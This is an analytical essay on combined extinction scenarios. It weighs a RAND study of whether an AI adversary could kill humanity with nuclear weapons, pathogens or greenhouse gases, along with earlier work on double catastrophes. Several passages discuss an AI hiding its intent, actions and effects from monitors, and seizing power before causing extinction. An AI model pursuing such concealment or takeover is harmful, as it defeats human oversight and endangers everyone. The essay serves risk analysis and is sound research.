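# Combined extinction scenarios: pandemic, nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases used together

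## Where the claim comes from and what it says

In a combined extinction scenario, two or more threats wipe out humanity together, but none of them would do so alone. Studies of human extinction usually consider one cause at a time. In Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute criticized this habit, writing that people discuss climate change and pandemics separately although they are not separate issues. Even if studies show that humanity would survive each threat alone, it might not survive them together.

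The idea came up again in May 2025 in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American think tank RAND. Michael Vermeer and his co-authors, Lathrop and Moon, asked whether an artificial intelligence could kill every human with nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases. They found large obstacles in each case, but noted that a capable adversary might combine methods, which could make some of the obstacles easier to overcome.

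### Extinction and lesser disasters

Whether that remark holds depends on what counts as extinction, and public debate is imprecise about this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings disaster. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts it at 99.99 percent and Elon Musk at around 20 percent. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25 percent, but his estimate is for "a catastrophic outcome", which could leave billions of people alive. Nobody can compare these numbers without knowing which disaster each person had in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

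Extinction means the death of every human, or of so many that the survivors die out. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors able to recover. The death toll alone is not enough to tell the two apart, because two disasters could leave equal numbers alive, and one population might grow back while the other died out over a few generations.

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) use a different threshold in *Double Catastrophe*. They apply "global catastrophic risk" to anything that would significantly harm or even destroy humanity at the global scale, including extinction. They also worry about survivors who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. They count this outcome, like extinction, as a permanent loss, and they expect such a population to be smaller and more vulnerable to later threats.

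A barrier is a physical, biological or practical limit that keeps a threat from causing extinction, such as the spread of people across the planet. An adversary is a person, group, state or AI system that intends to cause human extinction. A combined scenario is one in which two or more threats together cause an outcome that none would cause alone. If one threat would kill everyone by itself and a second only speeds this up, the case is not a combined scenario.

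### What the RAND team set out to test

Vermeer was sceptical when he proposed the project. He wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him "real, tangible concerns", more so than AI doom. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have.

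One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis of this form, but failing to find one would not prove it, since the team might have missed a scenario. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A scenario that the team could neither confirm nor rule out would not refute it, and one of their three verdicts was of this kind.

Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Forecasters often put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, but the team doubted that such predictions help to make policy or reduce risk. These forecasts have to account for motive as well as means. If the motive is assumed, the remaining questions are about physics, biology and logistics, which researchers can at least debate with evidence. The answer also largely applies to a human adversary with the same means.

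The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's verdicts. The outlet calls the exercise wargaming, while Vermeer describes an analysis of how an AI might exploit each threat. The team found "no plausible way" for an AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether the pathogen scenario presents a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility". They judged that deliberately mass-producing extremely potent greenhouse gases does present "a true extinction threat", though they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

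The first answer is close to a no. The second is that the team did not know, although Vermeer was slightly firmer in his article, where he called pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The third is that the threat exists but the AI's role in it is uncertain, which is presumably why the team spoke only of a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. In all three cases, they held that extinction was plausible only if an actor deliberately sought it, and that an AI would need four capabilities to cause it, the first being the objective itself.

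The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on extinction risks, sharply criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It approves of RAND's decision to study what AI could do instead of what it would want, but objects to nearly everything else. It sees no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three fields that RAND picked in advance. It also criticises RAND's test for each field, which it paraphrases as how easy it is to kill everyone "with only this intervention". The Observatory argues that conquerors rarely gain power by killing most of a population. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The Observatory argues that an AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

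The argument about conquest has some force against RAND's general conclusion about AI, but it is less relevant to combined threats because it shifts the question from how much several threats can do to who governs the survivors. The complaint about single interventions is more relevant. According to the Observatory, RAND set nuclear weapons aside as an extinction risk because "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk". That may well be right for a nuclear winter alone, but it does not settle what one would do to a population already reduced by something else.

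### The claim about combined methods

The RAND team raises the same point in its own text, quoted by The Sociable, writing that a capable adversarial actor "might choose to employ multiple methods together to extinguish humanity". In their example, which combines two of the three threats, an engineered pathogen might not have to "remain more than 99 percent lethal to humans" if the adversary also used nuclear weapons against the survivors.

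A threat can fall short of extinction because of one limit that is much harder to overcome than the rest. If a second threat does not face that limit, an adversary using both may not have to overcome it. In an invented world of 100 villages, threat A can destroy all but two particular villages, and threat B can destroy only a certain five. Neither threat can destroy every village alone, but together they might, provided that B's five include the two that A cannot reach. If the same limit protects those two villages from both threats, adding B achieves nothing.

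The claim therefore holds only if the two threats face different barriers and one can reach the people the other spares. RAND words it with suitable caution, saying that a pathogen "might not" need such lethality, and the quoted sentence gives no figure for how far the requirement would fall. The Sociable makes a stronger claim than the RAND statement it quotes, saying in its own voice that carrying out the scenarios in combination "would increase the probability of an extinction event".

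The RAND team made a second claim in the same account. They wrote that societal collapse and a drastic fall in population would make humanity less resilient to future natural catastrophes, so the risk of extinction could be high "even with a viable surviving human population". In this scenario, the adversary fails to kill everyone, but the survivors are still weak when a natural disaster that today's world would withstand kills them. This claim is about how long survivors stay in danger, so evidence for it does not support the claim about the pathogen, which is about how much an adversary must do, or vice versa.

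### Earlier accounts of combined threats

The second RAND claim has a clear precursor in *A singular chain of events* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009), a narrative of human extinction published in the journal *Futures*. The narrative has three blocks of events. In the first, several events severely reduce the human population within a few years. In the second, civilisation and its technology regress and the population shrinks further. In the third, global environmental events occur for which the remaining humans are no longer prepared, and the last of them dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000. The second block matters most to the argument because it removes the survivors' means of coping with the third. Without it, the population would recover from the first disaster before the next one came centuries later.

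The same issue of *Futures* carried a second scenario of this type, Carpenter and Bishop's *The seventh mass extinction* (2009), which runs from 2010 to about 2080 and moves through global warming, engineered organisms and finally an impact from space. Both papers were written to show that a sequence of events is coherent. They show which steps a path to extinction would need, but they are not evidence that each step would lead to the next. Other things being equal, a scenario with more steps is less likely to come true, even when the added detail makes it more convincing.

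Baum and colleagues worked through one such chain in detail. It starts with a proposal to cool the Earth by putting reflecting particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If the replacement stops, temperatures climb back towards where they would have been without the particles, at around 2 °C per decade in computer simulations, ten times the current rate of warming. Nobody would choose to let that happen, but a pandemic or a nuclear war might destroy society's ability to continue. The sudden warming would then hit people already weakened by the first disaster, who might no longer know which crops to plant from one year to the next. The result is a "double catastrophe", two distinct but related catastrophes that happen at the same time or close together.

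The first disaster would have to be enormous. If a broad coalition of countries ran the programme, then according to the paper, neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have stopped it, because both left major industrial countries functioning. Baum and colleagues say that they cannot rule out extinction but that survivors might adapt and rebuild, and they call their discussion of the aftermath exploratory.

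They did turn the scenario into a rule for deciding. Let D be the permanent destruction of advanced civilisation, S a world that uses the particles, N a world that does not, and V the value of civilisation carrying on. The expected gain from using the particles is then roughly

[1 − P(D|S)] × V − [1 − P(D|N)] × V = [P(D|N) − P(D|S)] × V

where P(D|S) is the probability of destruction in a world with the particles and P(D|N) the probability in a world without them. As long as V is positive and finite, its size does not affect which choice is better. Only the two probabilities do, and P(D|S) has to include the chance that a war or a pandemic interrupts the programme. A study of the climate alone would leave that chance out, and might recommend the particles for that reason.

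In 2019, the writer Ozy Brennan proposed a more general classification of combined threats, starting with examples from animals. Poaching and habitat loss together endanger rhinos. The black-footed ferret declined because it lost habitat and because hunting and plague reduced its prey, the prairie dog. Brennan did not expect the human case to match these closely, but thought threats to humanity might combine in at least three ways.

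- Several threats jointly shrink a population. A war might leave survivors in one remote country, where disease and natural disasters reduce them further, until they are too few to sustain themselves. (Biologists speak of Allee effects when a population does worse simply because it has become small.)
- One threat triggers another, as when climate change raises international tension and the tension leads to a world war.
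- Two conditions are each necessary. A hostile AI of limited ability might need a careless laboratory to do part of its work, and would fail without one.

RAND's pathogen example belongs with the jointly shrinking population, because each threat kills some of the people the other would have spared. Neither threat triggers the other; they occur together because an adversary chose to combine them. The double catastrophe is harder to classify, because the first disaster triggers the second by stopping the supply of particles, and both then harm the same survivors. Brennan did not present the list as complete, and the kinds plainly overlap.

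### Choice and coincidence

None of these earlier accounts requires an adversary. In the double catastrophe, every party may be trying to protect the planet. RAND's claim about the pathogen assumes that somebody wants everyone dead, so the threats can no longer be treated as independent. If two hypothetical threats each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking in any given year, for unrelated reasons, the chance of both striking in the same year would be one in a million. An adversary able to cause both could deliberately cause them in the same year. It could also choose the second to kill those who survived the first, whereas an accident would not be aimed at survivors.

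However, a deliberate attempt, unlike an accident, has to be prepared and concealed, and someone has to remain able to carry it out. An adversary who combines methods also has to succeed more than once. If two hypothetical attempts each had a one in ten chance of working, and their failures were independent, both would work only one time in a hundred. A combination may require less of each part, but it has more parts that can fail, so it does not necessarily help the adversary.

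RAND and the earlier writers disagree about how far extinction depends on intent. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. Baum and colleagues describe an accidental route to extinction that they cannot exclude, and Tonn and MacGregor describe a decline lasting centuries. Part of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. RAND's statement covers three threats, each pushed to the point of killing everyone, and it is hard to see how anyone would do that by mistake. In the accidental accounts, some people survive the first disaster, then die out through hunger, lost skills and bad luck. RAND's sentence about survivors who are less resilient to the next natural catastrophe allows for much the same thing, with an adversary needed only at the start.

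## What stops each threat from causing extinction alone

The RAND team found that a different limit stops each threat from causing extinction alone, and whether another threat could make up for it depends on what that limit is. A nuclear war would leave some regions able to grow food. A pandemic would miss people who have no contact with the sick. Heating the planet on purpose would take more manufacturing than anyone could easily hide. The evidence for these limits is uneven, and there is hardly any for a deliberate pandemic.

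### Nuclear war and the harvests that remain

Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that people live too far apart for that many explosions to reach everyone, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation. Vermeer also considers nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities spread around the planet, but argues that even the smokiest nuclear war would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

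The comparison with the meteor is weak evidence that humans would survive a nuclear war. The war could be far less destructive than the meteor and still cause extinction, because nobody knows how large a catastrophe humans can survive. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic work on the subject, some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. Models of cold and hunger are better evidence because they start from the food that people would have left.

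The cooling begins when burning cities give off soot, much of it black carbon, which absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so the smoke keeps rising. Rain and settling clear soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it lasts for years. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, describes the effects. Less sunlight reaches the ground, land cools quickly and the oceans slowly, and rainfall changes within two weeks. The smoke also damages the ozone layer, which lets more ultraviolet radiation through.

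The main attempt to estimate how many people this would kill came in 2022 from Lili Xia and Alan Robock of Rutgers University and eight colleagues. They modelled six scenarios, with 5 to 150 teragrams (million tonnes) of soot in the stratosphere. The five smaller scenarios represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest represents the United States and its allies at war with Russia. The researchers used a climate model to project temperature, rain and sunlight for the years after each war, then fed the results into a crop model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat and a model of ocean fisheries. They assumed that all other crops would suffer as much as those four, and estimated livestock from the remaining feed and pasture.

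In the smallest scenario, the simulated crops yielded 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years, a larger drop than any since the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began its records in 1961. In the largest scenario, average temperatures over the world's cropland fell by up to 14.8 °C. By comparison, the whole planet was about 5 °C colder than today during the last Ice Age. Crop calories in that scenario were down by around 90 percent in the third and fourth years.

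To get from harvests to deaths, Xia's team assumed that countries stop trading food and eat up their stores in the first year. In the second year, each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, which the team took as the minimum for survival, and everyone else gets nothing. If a country has N people and F kilocalories of food a day, the number who starve is

N − F / 1,911

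A hypothetical country with 10 million people and 5.7 billion kilocalories of food a day could feed about 3 million of them, and the other 7 million would die.

If people also eat half of the grain that would otherwise go to livestock, the death toll ranges from 255 million in the smallest scenario to 5.3 billion in the largest. The countries in the study had 6.7 billion inhabitants in 2010, so the worst case leaves about 1.4 billion alive. The toll excludes people killed directly by the explosions, who number up to 360 million. Subtracting them too leaves around a billion people.

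Most of these survivors would live because of where they are. The cooling is strongest in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere, where most nuclear-armed states lie. Australia does far better. Without trade, it would get almost half its calories from wheat, and its spring wheat production falls little in the simulations and sometimes rises. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. The team added that both countries would probably receive refugees from hungrier places, but the model does not include this migration.

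The rule for sharing food also guarantees some survivors, because it assumes that any food grown in a country keeps somebody alive. Under this rule, extinction could occur only if harvests failed completely everywhere. Real people would not share food so efficiently. They might fight over it, or divide it so evenly that nobody gets enough. The count of a billion is therefore a poor forecast, but the barrier to extinction depends on the underlying finding that some regions would still produce food.

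Xia's team left out many factors, some of which could raise the death toll and others lower it. Their crop model omitted fuel and fertiliser shortages, killing frosts and the loss of pollinators, and it assumed unlimited water for irrigation. The death count stops at the end of the second year, before the worst harvests of the largest scenario. The model also left out adaptations such as switching to hardier crops, building greenhouses and eating seaweed. The team doubted that people could make these changes in time for the second year. A smaller population with some food left might manage them later, and those later years matter more for extinction.

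Ultraviolet radiation is another omission. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations of wars that produce 5 and 150 teragrams of soot to estimate the harm to skin. Sunburn risk would rise significantly in the worst years, particularly for people with lighter skin. The paper also estimates the extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Skin cancer would be a burden on survivors but could hardly kill them all. Damage to crops from the same radiation could matter more, and the famine model could not account for it.

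Ananth Ranjithkumar, who led the study described in the University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, said that even a small regional war would spread radioactive fallout far beyond the blast sites. The consequences would therefore be global, but that doesn't mean the dose would be lethal everywhere.

A separate team at Penn State University found similar results for maize to those Xia's team found for crops in general. PreventionWeb reported that in the Penn State simulations, a regional war cut annual world maize production by 7 percent and a large global war cut it by 80 percent. The soot amounts in the report, 5.5 million and 165 million US tons, equal the 5 and 150 teragrams that Xia's team used. The agreement therefore supports the estimated effect of soot on harvests, but it isn't evidence that a war would produce that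 much soot.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists disagree sharply about that earlier step. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two groups that reached opposite conclusions about the same regional war using the same climate model. Michael Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, started with 5 teragrams of soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up instead of simulating the fires. In the model, well over half of the soot rose into the stratosphere within weeks. Average surface temperatures then fell to their lowest in 1,000 years, and growing seasons shortened by up to 40 days.

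Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, also simulated the fires. In their simulation, the fires produced about 3.7 teragrams of soot, most of it so low that rain soon washed it out, and the small effect on climate faded after a few years. When they put Mills's soot into their own climate model, the cooling was much stronger and lasted a decade or longer. The two groups therefore disagree about the fires and smoke but largely agree on how the climate would then respond.

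Robock and others objected that Reisner's simulation gave the fire too little fuel, covered only 40 minutes and assumed dry air. The fire never became a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's team accepted this but argued that a firestorm was unlikely in cities built mainly of concrete. They defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere does so early on. They also ran new simulations with more fuel. According to Hess, the amount of soot in these increased much less than the amount of fuel, because the fires ran short of oxygen.

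Reisner's team conceded that the effect of moisture needs more research, and this may be the weakest part of their case. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses, and the heat carries smoke upwards. Two atmospheric scientists, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps, later simulated firestorm plumes with and without moisture and found that the moist ones rose much higher. They concluded that dry simulations are unsuitable for modelling these plumes. Their finding counts against the Los Alamos result if firestorms form, but it doesn't show that firestorms would form.

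Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university and civilian scientists have tended to find that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have played it down. He thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear strategy has influenced their judgment, though he accepts that criticism of the civilian work can be valid. Interests may explain why the two groups doubt each other, but they don't settle how high smoke would rise. Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, and the studies that find severe effects come from a small number of researchers, many of whom rely on the same modelling data.

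The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own, and fallout was outside its remit. According to Ross's summary, existing studies agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, but disagree on whether that much would get there. The committee largely avoided taking sides. It found that uncertainty accumulates with each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. As a hypothetical example, if each of four steps could be out by a factor of two, the final answer could be out by a factor of sixteen in either direction. The committee therefore concluded that nobody can yet put precise figures on the outcome of any given nuclear war.

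The committee gave some reason to think that the largest famine scenario is too large. It suggested that a war would probably use about half of an arsenal rather than all of it, and its own large scenario involves 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in Xia's.

Whether a regional war would kill millions or billions matters a great deal for policy but less for extinction, because about a billion people survive even in Xia's results, and more would survive if Los Alamos is right. An error shared by both sides could undermine this barrier to extinction. Mills, Reisner and Xia all used versions of the Community Earth System Model, and if it underestimates the cooling of the Southern Hemisphere, all of them have overestimated the food there. This is one reason the National Academies want the same scenarios run on several models.

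### Pandemics and the people they miss

Even a highly lethal disease can't kill people it never infects. Vermeer calculated in Scientific American that a disease with a lethality of 99.99 percent would leave more than 800,000 people alive, while a few thousand could eventually revive the species, though the minimum viable population is disputed. His team at RAND thought the main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an adversary would have to reach them some other way. An AI would have to do this while the society that supplied its power was collapsing. The Sociable quotes the team as saying that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

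A community can be isolated because it is remote or because it keeps others out. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean drive visitors away. A research station in Antarctica is remote, but it takes in new crews and supplies. An island state can close its borders within days if its government decides to.

The 1918 influenza pandemic is the best historical test of such closures. It killed tens of millions of people and reached most of the inhabited world. In American Samoa, the naval governor John Poyer imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships, and nobody there died of the disease. Western Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away and under New Zealand's administration, let a ship with sick passengers land in November 1918, and more than a fifth of the population died.

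A difference between two places could be luck, so evidence from more places is stronger. Melissa McLeod and colleagues compared death rates in eleven South Pacific jurisdictions. Four of them, American Samoa, mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia, enforced strict maritime quarantine. All four delayed the influenza or kept it out, and they had lower excess death rates than the jurisdictions without such a quarantine. The disease reached Australia after a delay of some months and killed a smaller share of people there than in New Zealand.

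Closing off also worked in a few places on land. Gunnison, a mountain town in Colorado, blocked its roads and quarantined people who got off the train, and it had almost no cases. Howard Markel, a historian of medicine, and his colleagues searched American records for communities that largely escaped the disease and found only seven. Most were small or isolated, like Gunnison or a naval station on an island, and the researchers could not rule out luck.

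Remoteness alone did not protect people from the 1918 influenza. In Brevig Mission, a tiny settlement on the coast of Alaska, it killed 72 of about 80 inhabitants within days. People in such places often had no previous exposure and nobody to nurse them, so a single visitor could do more damage there than in a city. The communities that survived all had warning and an authority able to turn people away.

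Isolation had similar results during COVID-19. China and Western Australia worked as refuges for about two years, although neither is an island nation. Tonga and Kiribati had no outbreak until early 2022, and Tuvalu had none until late that year. But the virus infected dozens of people at a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020. Nearly every closed place eventually reopened or let the virus in, but by then there were vaccines, and the disease killed only a small fraction of those it infected. A government facing a disease that killed nearly everyone would have a much stronger reason to stay closed.

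An island refuge would also need to feed its people without imports. Researchers at the University of Otago and Adapt Research ranked 20 island nations as possible refuges from which a technological society could be rebuilt, and New Zealand came second. They looked for a closed, self-sufficient island whose people have the skills to rebuild. Avoiding extinction alone requires less, because subsistence farmers would be enough.

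Those who doubt that a pandemic could reach everyone have several arguments. It would have to spread to remote populations, get past people with rare genetic resistance and outrun every countermeasure. The long survival of our species also counts for something. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 what that survival implies about natural causes of extinction in general. If the chance of extinction in any year is p, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is

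(1 − p)^200,000

If p is one in 14,000, this is less than one in a million, so they concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000.

Other species offer some evidence that disease rarely causes extinction. Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty examined 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals since 1500 and found disease listed as a contributing cause in fewer than 4 percent. A native rat on Christmas Island did die out within about a decade of the arrival of ships' rats, and later DNA work pointed to a disease the ships' rats had brought. But the native rat lived only on one small island, while humans live on every continent and can decide to avoid each other.

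However, David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, argued in 2018 that the chance of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. For most of the last 200,000 years, people lived in small groups with little contact, and an infection that killed one group would often have spread no further. Today an infected passenger can cross the world in a day. Fewer communities are isolated than in 1918, and many that look remote depend on regular deliveries.

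These replies weaken the estimate for natural pandemics but don't overturn it, because the modern world also detects diseases and closes borders faster. However, every quarantine that worked in 1918 or 2020 worked against a disease that nobody was spreading deliberately. Poyer had to keep ships away from his island, but nobody was trying to kill the people on it. The historical evidence doesn't cover attacks by an adversary, which is a good reason for the RAND team's undecided verdict on pathogens.

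### Warming, ordinary and deliberate

RAND's team separates ordinary climate change from a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that even if an AI sped up ordinary warming, people would move to places that were still habitable, at the poles if necessary. The barrier to extinction in this case is Earth's range of climates, since some colder regions become mild as the tropics become too hot.

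Humans lose heat by sweating, which stops working when the air is hot and humid enough. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, measures this combination. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that nobody can survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for more than several hours. They estimated that such conditions would first appear in some regions at about 7 °C of global warming and spread to most places where people now live at 11 or 12 °C. Later experiments at Penn State with young, healthy volunteers put the limit several degrees lower, so the danger would begin at less warming than Sherwood and Huber estimated.

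Present policies are projected to lead to a little under 3 °C of warming by the end of this century. Even 12 °C would not make the whole planet too hot for people, because Sherwood and Huber's figure covers only the land where people live now. About 50 million years ago, the world was more than 10 °C warmer than in preindustrial times, and mammals lived in the Arctic. Those mammals did not depend on harvests, however, and they had far longer to adapt.

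In 2022 Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge and ten co-authors criticised this kind of reassurance, calling the possibility of extinction from climate change "dangerously underexplored". Their argument depends less on heat itself than on its effects on societies. If emissions and population growth are high, about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. Kemp's team thought hunger, conflict, disease and extreme weather could then reinforce each other until whole systems failed together. They also warned that warming could weaken humanity's ability to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

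This is a reasonable objection to Vermeer's account of people moving to the poles. Billions of people cannot resettle in the far north without crossing borders, and the soils there are often poor. Governments that failed to manage this migration could cause a global catastrophe. But Kemp's team did not describe, or claim to describe, how the last few million people would die. They proposed a research programme in which others would study, among other things, how social collapse could lead to extinction. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie answered that researchers already focus too much on implausibly high emissions. RAND's conclusion about extinction by warming alone holds up, though it is based on physical habitability and does not account for politics.

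RAND's third finding concerns deliberate warming with industrial gases, some of which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer writes that enough of them would leave no habitable place on Earth, so the planet's range of climates would not protect anyone. The obstacle is producing that much gas. He estimates that it would take a few hundred megatons, somewhat less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year. Plastic is made in thousands of plants around the world, and an adversary would need an industry of similar scale without a market for its product. It would have to build or take over factories, supply them with raw materials and energy, and keep them running without anyone questioning their purpose. According to The Sociable, RAND's team concluded that an AI would have to hide its intent, its actions and their effects.

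### How monitors found the missing CFC-11

The effects would be hard to hide, as a much smaller case shows. Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a chemical that destroys ozone, in foams and refrigerators. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end its production by 2010, and official reports put new production close to zero even before then. Old foam and equipment still leaked some CFC-11, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall a little faster every year as these sources ran down.

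Monitoring stations measure concentrations, not emissions, but one follows from the other. If C is the concentration, E the emissions per year, k the mass of gas that raises the concentration by one unit and τ the average time the gas survives in the atmosphere, then

change in C per year = E/k − C/τ

For CFC-11, τ is about 50 years, so with no emissions the concentration would fall by roughly 2 percent a year. A slower fall means that emissions are continuing, and the difference between the two rates can be used to calculate how large they are.

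In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline in CFC-11 had been steady from 2002 to 2012 and had then slowed by about half. Emissions had apparently risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. The team found that shifting air currents might account for up to half of the rise. Other chemicals that arrived in Hawaii along with the CFC-11 pointed to eastern Asia as the source. Since old foam does not suddenly leak faster, the team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

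Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted to using CFC-11. Stations in South Korea and Japan had also recorded bursts of the gas when the wind blew from certain directions. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced these bursts to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, by running weather models backwards. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were back at roughly their earlier level.

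The extra CFC-11 emissions began after 2012. Scientists reported them about six years later and published a location a year after that. This was slow, but the quantity was tiny. Even if RAND's "few hundred megatons" means only 200, that is about 15,000 times the extra CFC-11 that escaped in a year. Scientists would detect a release anywhere near that size far sooner.

After monitors find a source, someone still has to stop it. The foam manufacturers were cutting costs, and their government had signed the treaty and could close them down. An adversary that controlled a state, or that the state feared, might not care about being noticed. The Existential Risk Observatory's argument about an AI that has already gained power applies fully here, because this barrier works only while somebody else is free to act on what the monitors find.

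### The barriers compared

| Threat | Barrier | Strength of evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are dispersed, and some regions could still grow food | Fairly strong: even the most severe famine scenario leaves about a billion people | Most studies share one climate model, and the famine model omits fallout, ultraviolet damage and social collapse |
| Natural pandemic | Isolated communities avoid infection | Strong: the long survival of the species and the quarantines of 1918 | Modern travel leaves fewer places isolated |
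| Deliberate pandemic | The same communities, if nobody can reach them | Weak: no past quarantine faced an adversary | Whether anyone could pursue the survivors after society collapsed |
| Ordinary warming | Some land stays cool enough to live on | Fairly strong on heat, weak on politics | Hunger, conflict and disease might reinforce each other |
| Deliberate warming | Production is too large to hide | Moderate: monitors detected a far smaller release of CFC-11 | Whether anyone could stop the producer in time |

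## Testing the pathogen example by counting survivors

In RAND's example, a pathogen might not have to be more than 99 percent lethal if the adversary also used nuclear weapons against the survivors. Testing this requires estimates of how many people would survive both threats and the minimum number needed for the species to continue. That minimum is hard to set because it depends on how long the survivors have to last.

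### How few is too few

Conservation biologists call the threshold the minimum viable population. *Implications of the prevalence and magnitude of sustained declines* (Green, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the size at which a small, stable population runs only a tolerable risk of dying out over a stated period. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose both the risk and the period. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, a study by researchers in China, required a 99 percent chance of lasting 100 years and the retention of more than 90 percent of the fish's genetic diversity. The researchers tested this with VORTEX, a program that simulates individual animals and exposes them to several kinds of harmful chance events. Requiring only a 95 percent chance over 50 years would give a smaller number for the same fish.

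The genetic requirement shows how much the period matters. A small population loses diversity by chance, because the few individuals who carry a rare gene variant may happen not to pass it on. In the standard model, a population with an effective size of Nₑ keeps this share of its diversity after t generations:

[1 − 1/(2Nₑ)]^t

With human generations of 25 years, a population needs an effective size of about 19 to keep 90 percent of its genetic diversity for a century, about 190 for a thousand years, and about 1,900 for ten thousand years. Estimates of the minimum viable population range from hundreds to many thousands partly because they use different time spans.

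The effective size is roughly the number of individuals who breed, usually well below the headcount. It leaves out children and old people, and it falls further if a few parents have most of the offspring. If the effective size were a third of the headcount, a ratio invented for illustration, an effective size of 1,900 would mean 5,700 people. According to *Does source population size affect performance in new environments?*, a study of plants and salmon-like fish, populations are expected to suffer harmful inbreeding below an effective size of 50.

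Pertoldi and colleagues, in *On the brink between extinction and persistence*, propose judging populations by their harmonic mean, an average that even a temporary crash lowers sharply. A population that numbers 1,000 in nine generations and 10 in one has an ordinary average of 901 but a harmonic mean of about 92. Mark Schwartz, an environmental scientist who reviewed the paper, objected that any such figure encourages managers to let a population fall to the lowest permitted number, where mistakes are particularly harmful. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* adds the technical objection that small changes in the assumptions affect the minimum viable population more than they affect other measures of risk.

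Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, put the minimum for humans at a few thousand people. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, puts it at 100 to 1,000, assuming a sufficient balance of the sexes. Her estimate covers the genetic diversity needed to repopulate the Earth and includes no margin for famine or storms, which she treats separately.

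Falling below the minimum would not make extinction certain. Rodriguez gives the example of the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly. The example is evidence about genetics but little else, because those 350 people lived among millions of others who grew food, traded and maintained roads.

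### What past bottlenecks show

A bottleneck, a period when a population is very small, leaves traces in the DNA of later generations. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Wangjie Hu and his colleagues inferred from the genomes of 3,154 living people that human ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between around 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* notes that this figure excludes individuals who did not pass on their genes. If the finding is right, our ancestors lasted 117,000 years at a population size that is too small by some criteria.

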